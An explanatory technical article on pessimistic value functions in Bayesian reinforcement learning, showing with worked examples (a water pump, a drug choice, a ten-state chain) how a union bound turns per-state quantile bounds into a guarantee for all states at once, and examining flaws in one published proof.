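# Union bounds for pessimistic value functions in Bayesian reinforcement learning

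## What does it mean for a value estimate to be safe in every state at once?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act over many steps so as to collect as much reward as it can. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, a probability distribution describes what the agent does not know about its environment, and the agent revises that distribution as data come in. When data are scarce, the people who deploy the agent may want a cautious estimate of how well it will do, such as a pessimistic value function. This function assigns each situation the agent can be in a number that should lie at or below the true expected reward from there. The estimate usually comes with a probability, such as 95%, which may apply to a single situation, to the return from wherever the agent starts, or to all situations together. These are different guarantees, and the usual way to get one for all situations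 together is the union bound, an elementary inequality of probability theory.

### A small decision process

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has states (the situations), actions (the choices), and, for each action in each state, a reward and a probability of moving to each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

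A water pump is good, worn or failed each morning. A day of running earns 1. A good pump that runs is still good the next morning with probability 8/9, and otherwise worn. A worn pump that runs is still worn with probability 2/3, and otherwise failed. A failed pump never earns anything again. The operator may also overhaul a worn pump, which costs 3 and makes it good by the next morning. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

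A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, for example "always run". Its value function V gives the expected total discounted reward from each state, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, r is the reward, and the sum runs over next states s′. A state's value is today's reward plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's state. Under "always run", V(failed) = 0 and V(worn) = 1 + 0.9 × 2/3 × V(worn), so V(worn) = 2.5. Substituting this into the equation for the good state gives V(good) = 6.25. Overhauling whenever the pump is worn gives V(worn) = 2.73 and V(good) = 6.36, which is slightly better in both states. But a small change in the survival probability can reverse this ranking. If a worn pump survives the day with probability 3/4 instead of 2/3, the values under "always run" rise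 to 3.08 and 6.54, and it becomes the better policy.

### Learning the probabilities from a fixed log

In practice the operator doesn't know those fractions. Petrik and Russell (2019) study the batch setting in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, where the rewards are known but the transition probabilities must be estimated from a fixed dataset of past transitions, with no simulator and no further experiments. They name medical care, agriculture and robotics as fields where experimenting costs too much or takes too long.

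Suppose the log follows one pump, run every day until it failed on the twentieth. It stayed good 15 times, became worn once, stayed worn 3 times and then failed. The usual way to turn such counts into a distribution over probabilities is to use a Dirichlet distribution. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), describes the method. A Dirichlet prior has one number for each possible next state, which works like a count of imaginary observations. Adding the real counts to these numbers gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, which is also a Dirichlet. With one imaginary observation per possible next state, the worn pump's posterior has counts 4 (still worn) and 2 (failed), and the good pump's has 16 (still good) and 2 (worn). The average probability of staying in the same state is therefore 2/3 for a worn pump and 8/9 for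 a good one. An agent that treated these averages as the true probabilities would compute values of 2.5 for the worn pump and 6.25 for the good one.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use a pair of experiments to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first experiment runs the same policy many times in a single fixed model, and the returns differ because transitions are random. The second draws many models from the posterior and computes the policy's average return in each, and the averages differ because nobody knows which model is true. The first kind of variation is chance (also called internal or aleatoric uncertainty), and the second is ignorance (parametric or epistemic uncertainty). Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that chance tends to average out when a decision-maker adds up results over many items, such as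 the inventory costs of many kinds of supplies, which leaves ignorance as the main source of variation.

A pessimistic value function guards only against uncertainty about the model. If the operator knew for certain that a worn pump survives each day with probability 2/3, its value would be exactly 2.5, but one such pump in three would still fail after a single day and return 1. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly distinguishes percentile methods, which deal with an unknown but fixed model, from risk-averse methods, which take a known model and guard against bad luck in individual runs.

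### Three guarantees

The tool for cautious statements under a posterior is value at risk (VaR), a term from finance, where it typically refers to chance. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it for an uncertain quantity X and a level α as

VaR_α(X) = the largest t for which P(X ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α.

For the worn pump under "always run", the posterior puts 5% probability on a daily survival chance below 0.343. That chance corresponds to a value of 1.45, so the VaR of V(worn) at level 5% is 1.45 (strictly, the VaR is a supremum). For the good pump, the same calculation must account for uncertainty about both wear and failure, and it gives about 4.7.

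Write L(s) for the lower bound in state s and δ for the permitted error probability. A one-state guarantee concerns a state named in advance:

P( V(s) ≥ L(s) | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The figures 1.45 and 4.7 each satisfy this with δ = 5%. A guarantee for the return from the start concerns a weighted average of the values, with weights given by how likely the agent is to start in each state. If every pump starts out good, this is the same as the one-state guarantee for the good state. If half the fleet starts worn, the two come apart, because a bound that is too high for worn pumps can hide behind one that is comfortably low for good pumps. The all-states or simultaneous guarantee moves "every state" inside the probability:

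P( V(s) ≥ L(s) for every state s | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The pair 1.45 and 4.7 fails this test because both bounds hold together with posterior probability of only about 91%. At least one of them must be lower for that probability to reach 95%. Lowering a bound makes the estimate more pessimistic, but the all-states guarantee implies a guarantee for the return from any mix of starting states, including one chosen later.

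With two uncertain states the shortfall is small. With 100 states whose bounds each hold with probability 95%, all of them hold with probability 0.95 to the power 100, or 0.6%, if the bounds are independent. On average five of the bounds are wrong. Without independence, the probability that all hold could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. It is 0 if, for example, twenty of the bounds fail with probability 5% each and no two fail together, because one of them then always fails. The three guarantees coincide only in very small problems, such as one where a single non-terminal state has an uncertain future. Lobo and colleagues work through this example, as do Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*.

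### The percentile criterion

Most work on cautious policies is concerned with the return from the initial state. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) proposed choosing the policy π and the bound y together, to find the largest y such that the expected return of π is at least y with posterior probability 1 − δ. This percentile criterion maximises the VaR of the return. Behzadian and colleagues explain that δ = 0 means planning for the worst case, δ = 0.5 means maximising the median, and a small value such as 0.05 is the common choice. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the worst case is useless with a Dirichlet posterior, because every set of transition probabilities stays possible whatever the data. For example, even a very long log would not rule out a pump that fails on the first day it is worn.

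The criterion is still in use. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes optimising a quantile over a collection of candidate models as a common way to apply Bayesian reinforcement learning to fixed datasets. Its main objection is that N models allow only N levels of pessimism.

Delage and Mannor found that the difficulty of optimising the percentile criterion exactly depends on the form of uncertainty. If the transitions are known and the uncertainty about rewards is Gaussian, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which can be solved efficiently. For general uncertainty about transitions it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for every instance would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that have none known.

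Sources disagree about whether the case in between, independent Dirichlet posteriors like the pump's, can be solved efficiently. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz say it can. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, including Mannor, describe only an approximation, which maximises a second-order estimate of the expected return. Its solution comes close to the percentile optimum once every action has enough observations in every state, but the estimate is non-convex in the policy, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, also write that exact optimisation "remains difficult" with Dirichlet priors, and this more cautious view is probably right.

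Meraklı and Küçükyavuz cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard when one policy must work for every model the posterior allows, even if the goal is only to maximize the average value over a finite list of models. Quantiles add another difficulty because the quantile of a sum is generally not the sum of the quantiles. As Song and colleagues observe, the posterior quantile of a policy's value therefore has no Bellman equation in general, so it can't be computed by working from state to state.

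The percentile criterion has no Bellman-style equation, so researchers use a lower bound on it that does. This equation relates the bound in each state to the bounds in the states that follow, and the resulting proofs cover all states together. Lobo and colleagues note that the criterion concerns only the return from the start, while their method guarantees the value of every state. Song and colleagues also prove a bound for all states together, then use it for one state at a time. Many users of these methods therefore get a simultaneous guarantee they did not ask for, along with any extra pessimism it brings.

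### Who needs every state

Petrik and Russell's practical argument for a lower bound requires the bound to hold only at the initial state. If the bound there is low, stakeholders know that the policy may do badly, and they can gather more data, keep the policy they already have, or build a better model. Someone who always starts the agent in the same state and never looks at the value function again doesn't need the bound to hold in other states.

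The all-states guarantee is for people who cannot name the relevant state beforehand, such as a company that buys second-hand pumps in whatever condition the seller offers. An operator who hands a running system to an automatic controller on day 30 also needs it, because the bound has to hold for the state the system is in that day. That state depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so it can carry information about whether the bound is right, and a 95% guarantee for a state fixed in advance does not automatically apply to it. A similar problem arises when someone starts the agent wherever the lower bound L(s) is highest, since this tends to pick out states where L(s) is too high. A simultaneous guarantee avoids both problems because, when it holds, the bound is correct in every state, however that state was reached or chosen.

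### Whose probability is it?

"With probability 95%" has two readings here. In the Bayesian reading, as Petrik and Russell put it, the data are fixed and the true transition probabilities are random. The operator has this one 20-day log, and the bounds hold in models that make up 95% of the posterior probability. In the frequentist reading, the true model is fixed and the dataset is random. If the same pump type produced many logs and the operator computed bounds from each, at least 95% of the logs would give valid bounds. Petrik and Russell prove both kinds of guarantee for all states at once.

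An exercise in the textbook-style introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) illustrates the frequentist logic. The method uses the data to build a set of plausible transition probabilities, called an ambiguity set, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. Although the set, the policy and this worst-case return all vary with the data, the probability that the policy achieves at least this return is no smaller than the probability that the set contains the true model.

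Neither reading implies the other. Suppose worn pumps of some type survive a day with probability only 0.02, and the operator again logs one pump until it fails. The lowest bound comes from a log in which the pump fails on its first worn day. With the same prior as before, that log gives a 95% lower bound of 0.025 on the survival probability, and every other log gives a higher one. The bound is therefore always too high, so its frequentist coverage for this pump type is zero. The Bayesian statement still holds, because the bound is right 95% of the time across pump types drawn from the prior, and only 2% of those are this fragile. Whether the 95% figure applies in practice depends on whether real pumps resemble the prior.

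The Bayesian reading is simpler in one respect: it treats the data as fixed, which also fixes the policy computed from them, so a guarantee proved for each policy separately applies to the chosen one. A frequentist guarantee has to account for the chosen policy changing from one dataset to another.

### The union bound

Both readings use the same arithmetic to get from single states to all of them. Let B₁, …, B_S be the events that the bound fails in state 1, …, state S. Then

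P(at least one of B₁, …, B_S) ≤ P(B₁) + … + P(B_S).

To prove the inequality, let N be the number of states where the bound fails. The indicator of "at least one failure" is 1 if the bound fails in any state and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds N, and its expectation is at most N's. The indicator's expectation is the probability of at least one failure, and N's is the sum of the failure probabilities of the individual states.

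The union bound does not require the failures to be independent. In the pump example, it caps the probability of at least one wrong bound at 10%, and the actual probability is about 9%. For 100 states with bounds that each hold with probability 95%, the failure probabilities sum to 5, which is useless as a cap because no probability exceeds 1. If each bound instead fails with probability δ/S, where δ = 5% and S = 100 is the number of states, then each holds with probability 99.95%, and all 100 hold together with probability at least 95%.

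## How does splitting the error probability across states give the guarantee?

Giving each state an error share of δ/S still requires a way to compute the bounds. For one fixed policy, the lower δ/S quantile of each state's posterior value is a valid bound, but without a Bellman equation, such quantiles don't help build a good policy. Lobo and colleagues therefore split δ over single Bellman updates instead of whole values. Their method takes a quantile at every step, and a short proof shows that the resulting value function lies below the true one in every state with probability at least 1 − δ.

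### A Bellman update with a quantile in it

Take a candidate value function v and a model with transition probabilities P. The one-step return from action a in state s is

X(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the reward r may depend on where the agent ends up. P is uncertain under the posterior, so X(s, a) is an uncertain number even though v is fixed. An ordinary Bellman update would use its average. The VaR Bellman operator T uses its lower α-quantile and then picks the best action:

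(T v)(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ X(s, a) ].

To evaluate a deterministic policy π, the operator T uses the action π(s) instead of maximizing over actions. The pessimistic value function v̂ is the fixed point of T, meaning T v̂ = v̂.

Exactly one such function exists because T has two properties. First, T is monotone, meaning that raising v in some states cannot lower T v. X(s, a) is an average with non-negative weights, so raising v cannot lower it in any model, and hence cannot lower its quantile or the maximum over actions. Second, adding c to v in every state adds exactly γc to T v, because probabilities sum to 1 and the change therefore adds γc to X(s, a) in every model.

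Suppose that u and v differ by at most c in every state. Then u ≤ v + c, so T u ≤ T v + γc, and the same holds with u and v exchanged. Each application of T therefore multiplies the largest difference between two functions by at most γ, so T is a contraction. This means T has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting function.

Song and colleagues write the fixed point as a nested expression, with transition probabilities redrawn from the posterior and a new quantile taken at every step. In reality, one unknown model governs all the steps. The operator therefore solves a substitute problem whose solution is not the quantile of the policy's total return, so the guarantee needs a proof.

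In the water pump example, a failed pump has a known future, so the 5% error probability can be split between the other two states, 2.5% each. Under the posterior, there is a 2.5% probability that a worn pump's daily survival chance is below 0.284, and a 2.5% probability that a good pump's chance of staying good is below 0.713. Applying the operator to v = 0 gives 1 for both states, the reward for one day's running. The second update gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.284 = 1.26 for the worn pump and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 for the good one, because the good pump has value 1 the next day whether or not it wears. The third gives 1.32 and 2.54, and the values settle at 1.34 and 3.76.

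The bounds of 1.45 and 4.7 were higher, but each was valid only for one state named in advance. The good pump's bound drops further than the worn pump's because it combines an unlucky rate of wear with an unlucky rate of failure. The operator also changes the decision for a worn pump, since overhauling it was slightly better than running it with average probabilities but is worse with quantiles. An overhaul costs 3 and delivers a good pump worth only 3.76 the next day, for a value of −3 + 0.9 × 3.76 = 0.38, compared with 1.34 for running.

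### Value iteration on posterior draws

Most problems have no handy formula for the quantiles, so the algorithm of Lobo and colleagues estimates them from a sample:

1. Draw M complete models from the posterior, and set the value of every state to 0.
2. For each state and action, compute the one-step return in each of the M models, using the current values.
3. Pick out the α-quantile of these M numbers. With 1,000 draws and α = 0.005 it is the sixth-smallest, since 995 of the 1,000 returns are at least that large.
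4. Set the state's new value to the largest quantile among its actions, and record that action as the policy.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ.

The algorithm keeps the same M models throughout, so the sampled operator is also a contraction, and the stopping rule ensures that the result is within ε of the operator's fixed point. A sweep through all states takes on the order of S²AM operations, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. This is 12.5 million for 50 states, 5 actions and 1,000 models. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, 66 sweeps are enough. If the posterior is normal, the quantile is the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations, and the algorithm can use that formula instead.

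### From one step to every state

Proposition 3.2 of Lobo and colleagues guarantees that, with α = δ/S, the posterior probability that v̂ lies at or below the true value function in all states is at least 1 − δ. The proof starts by fixing the data and a deterministic policy π. This makes v̂ a fixed list of S numbers, and only the true model is still random.

Call the one-step inequality at state s the condition

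v̂(s) ≤ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v̂(s′),

where P now holds the true transition probabilities and r(s) is the expected reward for one step under them. The left side is the quantile that the operator computed, and the right side is the one-step return in the true model. Both sides use v̂ for the next state, so checking the inequality at one state requires only that state's transition probabilities.

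**If the inequality holds in every state, v̂ is a lower bound everywhere.** Write the S inequalities together as v̂ ≤ r + γPv̂, with P as a matrix whose rows give the next-state probabilities under π. The true value function satisfies v = r + γPv. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(I − γP)(v̂ − v) ≤ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse of I − γP is the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, and none of its entries is negative, because no probability is. Multiplying both sides by a matrix without negative entries preserves the inequality, so v̂ − v ≤ 0 in every state.

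The same argument works without matrices. Let m be the largest amount by which v̂ exceeds v in any state. In a state where the excess is m, the one-step inequality limits it to γ times the average excess over the next states, and that average is at most m. So m ≤ γm, which means m can't be positive when γ is below 1.

For each state, by the definition of VaR, the true one-step return falls below its posterior α-quantile with probability at most α = δ/S.

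By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the S inequalities fails is at most S × δ/S = δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, they all hold and v̂ is at or below v in every state.

The domination lemma, the middle part of this argument, is older than the VaR operator. Petrik and Russell prove it with the same matrix inverse for robust updates, which take the worst case over an ambiguity set. The lemma doesn't involve probability, so it works with any method of making the S inequalities hold at the same time.

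The union bound does not need independence, so states may be correlated under the posterior, for instance because the same worn bearing affects several of them. If the posteriors for different states are independent, the inequalities all hold at once with probability at least (1 − α)^S, and Song and colleagues use this to prove the guarantee with α = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/S). For ten states and δ = 5%, this raises α only from 0.5% to 0.512%.

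### Two slips in the printed proof

The proof of Proposition 3.2 in the appendix of Lobo and colleagues has two errors, though the result for deterministic policies is correct. The first is that it uses the domination lemma backwards: it infers the one-step inequalities from v̂ ≤ v, whereas the lemma infers v̂ ≤ v from the inequalities. The second is that it then treats the two events as equally likely and writes

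P( v̂ ≤ v in every state ) = P( the one-step inequality holds in every state ).

The equals sign should be "at least". The implication as printed means the left side is at most equal to the right, so a lower bound on the right does not give a lower bound on the left.

The pump example shows that the equality can fail. Suppose that a good pump stays good with true probability 0.70, just below the 0.713 that the bound assumes, and that a worn pump survives the day with probability 2/3. The one-step inequality fails for the good pump, because an update with the true probabilities and the pessimistic values gives 3.73, less than 3.76. Yet both bounds are valid, since the true value is 4.53 for the good pump, against a bound of 3.76, and 2.5 for the worn pump, against a bound of 1.34. The worn pump's true value exceeds its bound by enough to make up for the error at the good pump. The inequalities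 are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a valid bound, and the actual probability that v̂ is valid can exceed 1 − δ.

The last line of the printed proof sets the failure probability equal to δ, but it should be at most δ. The proof also omits rewards from the one-step inequality. This is harmless when the reward depends only on the state and action, because it cancels from both sides. When the reward also depends on the next state, as Lobo and colleagues allow, it has to stay inside the quantile.

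### Policies that randomise

The proposition covers "every policy", which under the paper's definition includes policies that choose actions at random. For these, the evaluation operator takes the quantile for each action and averages the quantiles, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The proof, however, covers only policies that take a single action π(s) in each state. This gap matters more than the slips, because an error probability of δ/S per state does not always give the guarantee for a randomised policy.

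Suppose a doctor picks one of ten drugs at random. Each drug either cures everyone or cures no one, and a cure earns a reward of 1. The model has three states (ill, cured and not cured), so splitting δ = 5% evenly gives each state an error probability of 1.67%. If each drug independently has a posterior probability of exactly 1.67% of being useless, the lower 1.67% quantile of its return is 1, because the return is at least 1 with probability 98.33%. The average of the ten quantiles is also 1, so the computed bound for an ill patient is 1. But the true value is below 1 if any of the ten drugs is useless, so the bound fails with a probability of about 15%, although it was supposed to fail with a probability of at most 5%.

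For a randomised policy, the inequality can fail at a state only if the return of at least one action falls below its own quantile. By a second union bound, over actions, the probability of this is at most Aα, so setting α to δ/(SA) restores the guarantee. Another option is to keep α at δ/S and take one quantile of the averaged return instead of averaging the quantiles. This requires the joint posterior of the actions' returns in a state, and it can favour a random mixture when the errors of different actions partly cancel.

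The drug example has an extreme posterior. If the returns of the different actions are jointly normal, δ/S is enough, because the standard deviation of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the standard deviations. The gap also doesn't affect the policy that the algorithm returns, which is deterministic because the maximum selects one action in each state. Song and colleagues restrict their version of the result to deterministic policies. Users often want deterministic policies anyway. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of medical treatment, where a doctor may find it hard to justify a choice made by a random number generator.

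### Why the number of actions drops out

Petrik and Russell divide δ by the number of state–action pairs, SA, while Lobo and colleagues divide it by the number of states, S. The resulting levels can differ greatly. The table gives both for three problems on which Lobo and colleagues test their method, with δ = 5%. The last column shows how far below the mean the two quantiles lie if the one-step return is normal.

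| Problem | States | Actions | δ/S | δ/(SA) | Standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming up a river | 5 | 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 2.3 and 2.6 |
| Pest population | 50 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 3.1 and 3.5 |
| Inventory | 30 | 30 | 0.17% | 0.0056% | 2.9 and 3.9 |

For the inventory problem, the smaller level also makes sampling much harder. On average, only one posterior draw in 18,000 falls below the 0.0056% quantile, compared with one in 600 for the 0.17% quantile.

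Petrik and Russel build ambiguity sets from credible regions, which contain the true transition probabilities with a stated posterior probability. One reason they divide δ among state-action pairs, rather than only among states, is that their guarantee covers all deterministic policies at once. For every state-action pair, at least one of those policies takes that action in that state, so every pair needs a share of δ. This stronger guarantee lets someone compare many policies later without recomputing anything.

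A second method, RSVF, also allows an error probability of δ/(SA) for each state-action pair, but it fits its ambiguity sets to the value functions it computes. Its guarantee covers only the policy it returns. The division by A is therefore unnecessary, because the domination lemma requires the inequality only for the action that this policy takes in each state. Even large errors in the estimates for other actions would not invalidate the bound for the returned policy.

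Choosing the action adds nothing to the error probability, even though picking the best-looking of many options tends to pick an overestimate. This is because fixing the data also fixes the policy and the value function, and the proposition holds for each deterministic policy.

For a frequentist, the chosen action varies with the data. Suppose that 20 actions all have a true value of 0, and that each is measured with independent normal error of standard deviation 1. For an action chosen before seeing the data, the measurement minus 1.645 is a valid 95% lower bound. But if an agent picks the action with the highest bound, that bound is above the true value whenever any of the 20 measurements exceeds 1.645, which happens 64% of the time. To keep the guarantee for the chosen action, the frequentist has to split δ across the actions as well as the states.

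Now suppose the true values come from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reading of x gives a posterior centred on x/2 with standard deviation 0.71, so the 95% lower bound is x/2 − 1.16. This bound holds with posterior probability 95% for every action, including the one with the highest bound, because the agent chose that action using only readings already included in the posterior. The prior corrects for the choice by pulling high readings down. If the prior is far too wide, this correction disappears and the 64% figure returns.

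Frequentist methods have the same problem with the value function. If worn pumps happened to last unusually long in the log, that raises both the estimated survival chance and v̂ for the worn pump. An interval that is valid for a value function chosen before seeing the log may therefore not be valid for one computed from it. The usual remedy is to build a confidence set for the transition probabilities themselves. The guarantee then holds for every value function and every policy, but the set must be larger.

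*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) writes transition probabilities as expressions in unknown parameters and learns an interval for each expression that is not a known constant. Each interval misses the true value with probability at most δ divided by the number of such expressions. By the union bound, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. When they are, any policy's worst-case value over the intervals is a lower bound on its true value in every state. The split of δ depends on the number of unknown expressions in the model, not on the number of states the chosen policy might visit.

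The Bayesian shortcut assumes exact posterior quantiles. An algorithm that estimates them from M draws chooses its actions partly on sampling noise, so the frequentist argument applies again. Lobo and colleagues control this noise with a second union bound, which gives each state a share ζ/S of a separate error probability ζ. Strictly, the share should be ζ/(SA), because the maximum can fall on any action whose quantile the draws overestimate. This correction is minor because the number of draws in their result grows only logarithmically in S/ζ.

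### A ten-state chain

As an example, a process moves through a chain of ten states. In each state it either advances to the next one or ends with no reward, and advancing from the tenth earns a reward of 1. There is only one action and no discounting. Each state has its own unknown probability q of advancing, and the data contain 99 attempts in each state, all successful. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure as the prior, the posterior for each q is Beta(100, 1), the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet distribution. The ten posteriors are independent.

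Under Beta(100, 1), the probability that q is below x is x¹⁰⁰. With δ = 0.05 and ten states, α is 0.005, and the α-quantile of q is 0.005^(1/100) = 0.9484. In the last state the one-step return is q itself, so the bound there is 0.948. One state earlier, the return is q times 0.9484, and its α-quantile is 0.9484² = 0.899. Each further step back multiplies the bound by 0.9484. The bound is 0.767 with five advances to go and 0.9484¹⁰ = 0.589 at the start.

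The process ends after at most ten steps, so ten backward updates give v̂ exactly, even though the operator without discounting is not a contraction in the sense used above. For the same reason, the sum I + P + P² + … stops after P⁹, so I − P has an inverse with no negative entries. The domination lemma therefore applies, and all ten bounds hold together with posterior probability at least 95%. Using the product rule for independent states would raise the bound at the start only from 0.589 to 0.590.

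Without the formula for the quantile, the operator would have to estimate the quantile from posterior draws. Lobo and colleagues calculate that an error of at most ε with probability 1 − ζ takes about ln(2/ζ)/(2η²ε²) draws, where η is the posterior density of the one-step return at the quantile. In the last state of the chain, η is about 0.53, so an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability would take about 66,000 draws. This is far more than necessary, because the calculation uses an inequality that controls the error at all quantiles at once, and estimates of how much probability lies below a point vary much less in the tail than near the median. The standard normal approximation for a single quantile gives about 700 draws.

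Even with 99 successes and no failures in every state, the lower bound on the start value is 0.589, about a third below the posterior mean of 0.905. The start value is the product of the ten advance probabilities, so it can be as low as 0.589 only if their geometric mean is at most 0.948. Under the posterior, each advance probability has only a 1-in-200 chance of being that low.

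## How fast does the bound loosen as states are added?

The ten-state chain used the 0.5% quantile in each state. A problem with 1,000 states needs the 0.005% quantile, and one with a million states needs the 0.000005% quantile. The quantile level falls in proportion to 1/S, but the quantile's value falls much more slowly because most posteriors have thin tails.

### The penalty for one step

Suppose that an action's one-step return has a normal posterior with standard deviation σ. Its lower α-quantile is then the mean minus Φ⁻¹(1 − α)·σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Lobo and colleagues calculate σ from the posterior covariance of the transition probabilities and the values of the possible next states. It is large when data are scarce and the next states differ a lot in value, and it is zero when they are all worth the same. With α = δ/S, each update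 subtracts a penalty of Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/S)·σ. For δ = 5%, this gives:

| States | Level per state | Penalty in standard deviations | Data per state to match the one-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 1 × |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 2.5 × |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 4.0 × |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 5.6 × |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 5.33 | 10.5 × |

The probability that a normal variable lies more than z standard deviations below its mean shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2), so the multiplier grows roughly as √(2 ln(S/δ)). Going from one state to ten adds 0.93 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.60. The multiplier depends only on the ratio S/δ, so a simultaneous 95% guarantee for 1,000 states has the same one-step penalty as a 99.995% guarantee for one state.

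The last column follows because σ shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of that state and action. The penalty at 1,000 states is 2.37 times the one-state penalty, so reducing it to the one-state level takes 2.37² = 5.6 times as many observations. If 100 observations were enough for one state, each of the 1,000 states would need about 560.

If an operator's log has a fixed length, more states mean fewer observations of each, which is a bigger problem than the union bound. Song and colleagues prove that, with N observations in total, the average one-step shift is proportional to 1/√(n̄N), where n̄ is the fraction of observations that fall in the state. If the visits are spread evenly, n̄ is 1/S and the shift grows by a factor of √S. For 1,000 states, having fewer observations of each makes the penalty about 32 times larger, and the union bound then multiplies it by 2.37. Any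 method that learns about each state separately has this problem, with or without a union bound.

### From one step to the whole return

Theorem 3.4 of Lobo and colleagues limits how much the method can lose over the whole return. Let ρ* be the best achievable value of the percentile criterion, and ρ̂ the pessimistic value at the start, computed with α = δ/S. Then

ρ* − ρ̂ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × max over s and a of ( VaR_{1−(1−δ)/S}[X(s, a)] − VaR_{δ/S}[X(s, a)] ),

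where X(s, a) is the one-step return computed with v̂. The bracket is the distance between a very high and a very low quantile of the same return.

To see why, let π* be the policy that achieves ρ*, and let P be its transition matrix in any given model. The gap at each state s is the one-step return of π*'s action in this model minus v̂(s). Multiplying the gaps by (I − γP)⁻¹ gives the difference between π*'s true value and v̂. This matrix is the non-negative one from the domination lemma, and each of its rows sums to 1/(1 − γ), so the difference is at most the largest gap divided by 1 − γ.

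The remaining step is to bound the gaps. The operator picks the action with the highest δ/S quantile, so v̂(s) is at least as high as that quantile for π*'s action. In each state, the one-step return exceeds its upper quantile with probability at most (1 − δ)/S. By the union bound, the probability that this happens in at least one state is at most 1 − δ. So with probability at least δ, no gap is larger than the bracket, and the return of π* is at most ρ̂ plus the stated bound. The δ-quantile of that return, ρ*, therefore has the same upper limit.

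If only one state is uncertain, the two quantiles are equal and the loss is zero. With 1,000 states and δ = 5%, they are the 0.005% and 99.905% quantiles.

Theorem 3.5 describes what happens as the number of observations N grows and the posterior becomes normal:

lim √N (ρ* − ρ̂) ≤ 2Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/S) σmax / (1 − γ) ≤ √(8 ln(S/δ)) σmax / (1 − γ).

The term σmax/√N is approximately the largest posterior standard deviation of any one-step return. With plenty of data, the loss is at most about √(8 ln(S/δ))·σmax / ((1 − γ)√N). Both inequalities trade some accuracy for a simpler formula. At 1,000 states, the quantiles in Theorem 3.4 are 7.0 standard deviations apart, while the two expressions in Theorem 3.5 give upper bounds of 7.8 and 8.9. With one state, the distance is zero, but the bounds are 3.3 and 4.9.

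The discount factor matters far more in these formulas than the number of states. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − γ) by ten. It would take about 10⁵⁹ states for the multiplier Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/S) to reach ten times its one-state value. Raising γ also makes σmax larger, because values can range over an interval proportional to 1/(1 − γ). *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* has an error bound for a different pessimistic operator that shows both effects. It contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)² and the square root of ln(2SA/δ). The same change in γ multiplies that bound by 110, whereas going from ten state–action pairs to ten million multiplies it by 1.8.

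The factor 1/(1 − γ) is a worst case, in which the agent incurs the largest penalty at every step forever. In the expansion that Song and colleagues derive, each state's penalty counts in proportion to the expected discounted number of visits to that state. A good pump has 6.25 expected discounted days of running under the average probabilities, not 10, because it eventually fails and a failed pump has no uncertainty left. For the pump log, Theorem 3.4 bounds the loss from the good state at about 5.0. The value actually falls from 4.7 to 3.76, a loss of about 0.9. The bound is useless here, since a pump that always runs can't be worth less than zero. The theorems show how the loss scales, but not how large it is in a given problem.

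### Skewed posteriors

The square root of the logarithm comes from the normal distribution, and posteriors for rare failures are not normal. Under a Beta(n, 1) posterior like those in the chain, the δ/S quantile of the advance probability q is (δ/S)^(1/n), and the negative logarithm of this quantile is

ln(S/δ)/n.

The penalty on the log scale grows linearly with ln(S/δ). For large n, the standard deviation is about 1/n, and the quantile lies about ln(S/δ) − 1 standard deviations below the mean. With δ = 5%, that is 2.0 standard deviations for one state, 4.3 for ten, 8.9 for 1,000 and 15.8 for a million.

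However, as long as every new attempt succeeds, the log penalty shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so matching the one-state penalty at 1,000 states takes only 3.3 times as many observations. When the posterior is skewed in the other direction, the union bound barely loosens the lower bound. If all 99 attempts had failed, the posterior would be Beta(1, 100), whose mean and standard deviation are both about 0.01. Since a probability can't be negative, no lower bound can be much more than one standard deviation below the mean, and the 5% quantile is already 0.95 standard deviations below it.

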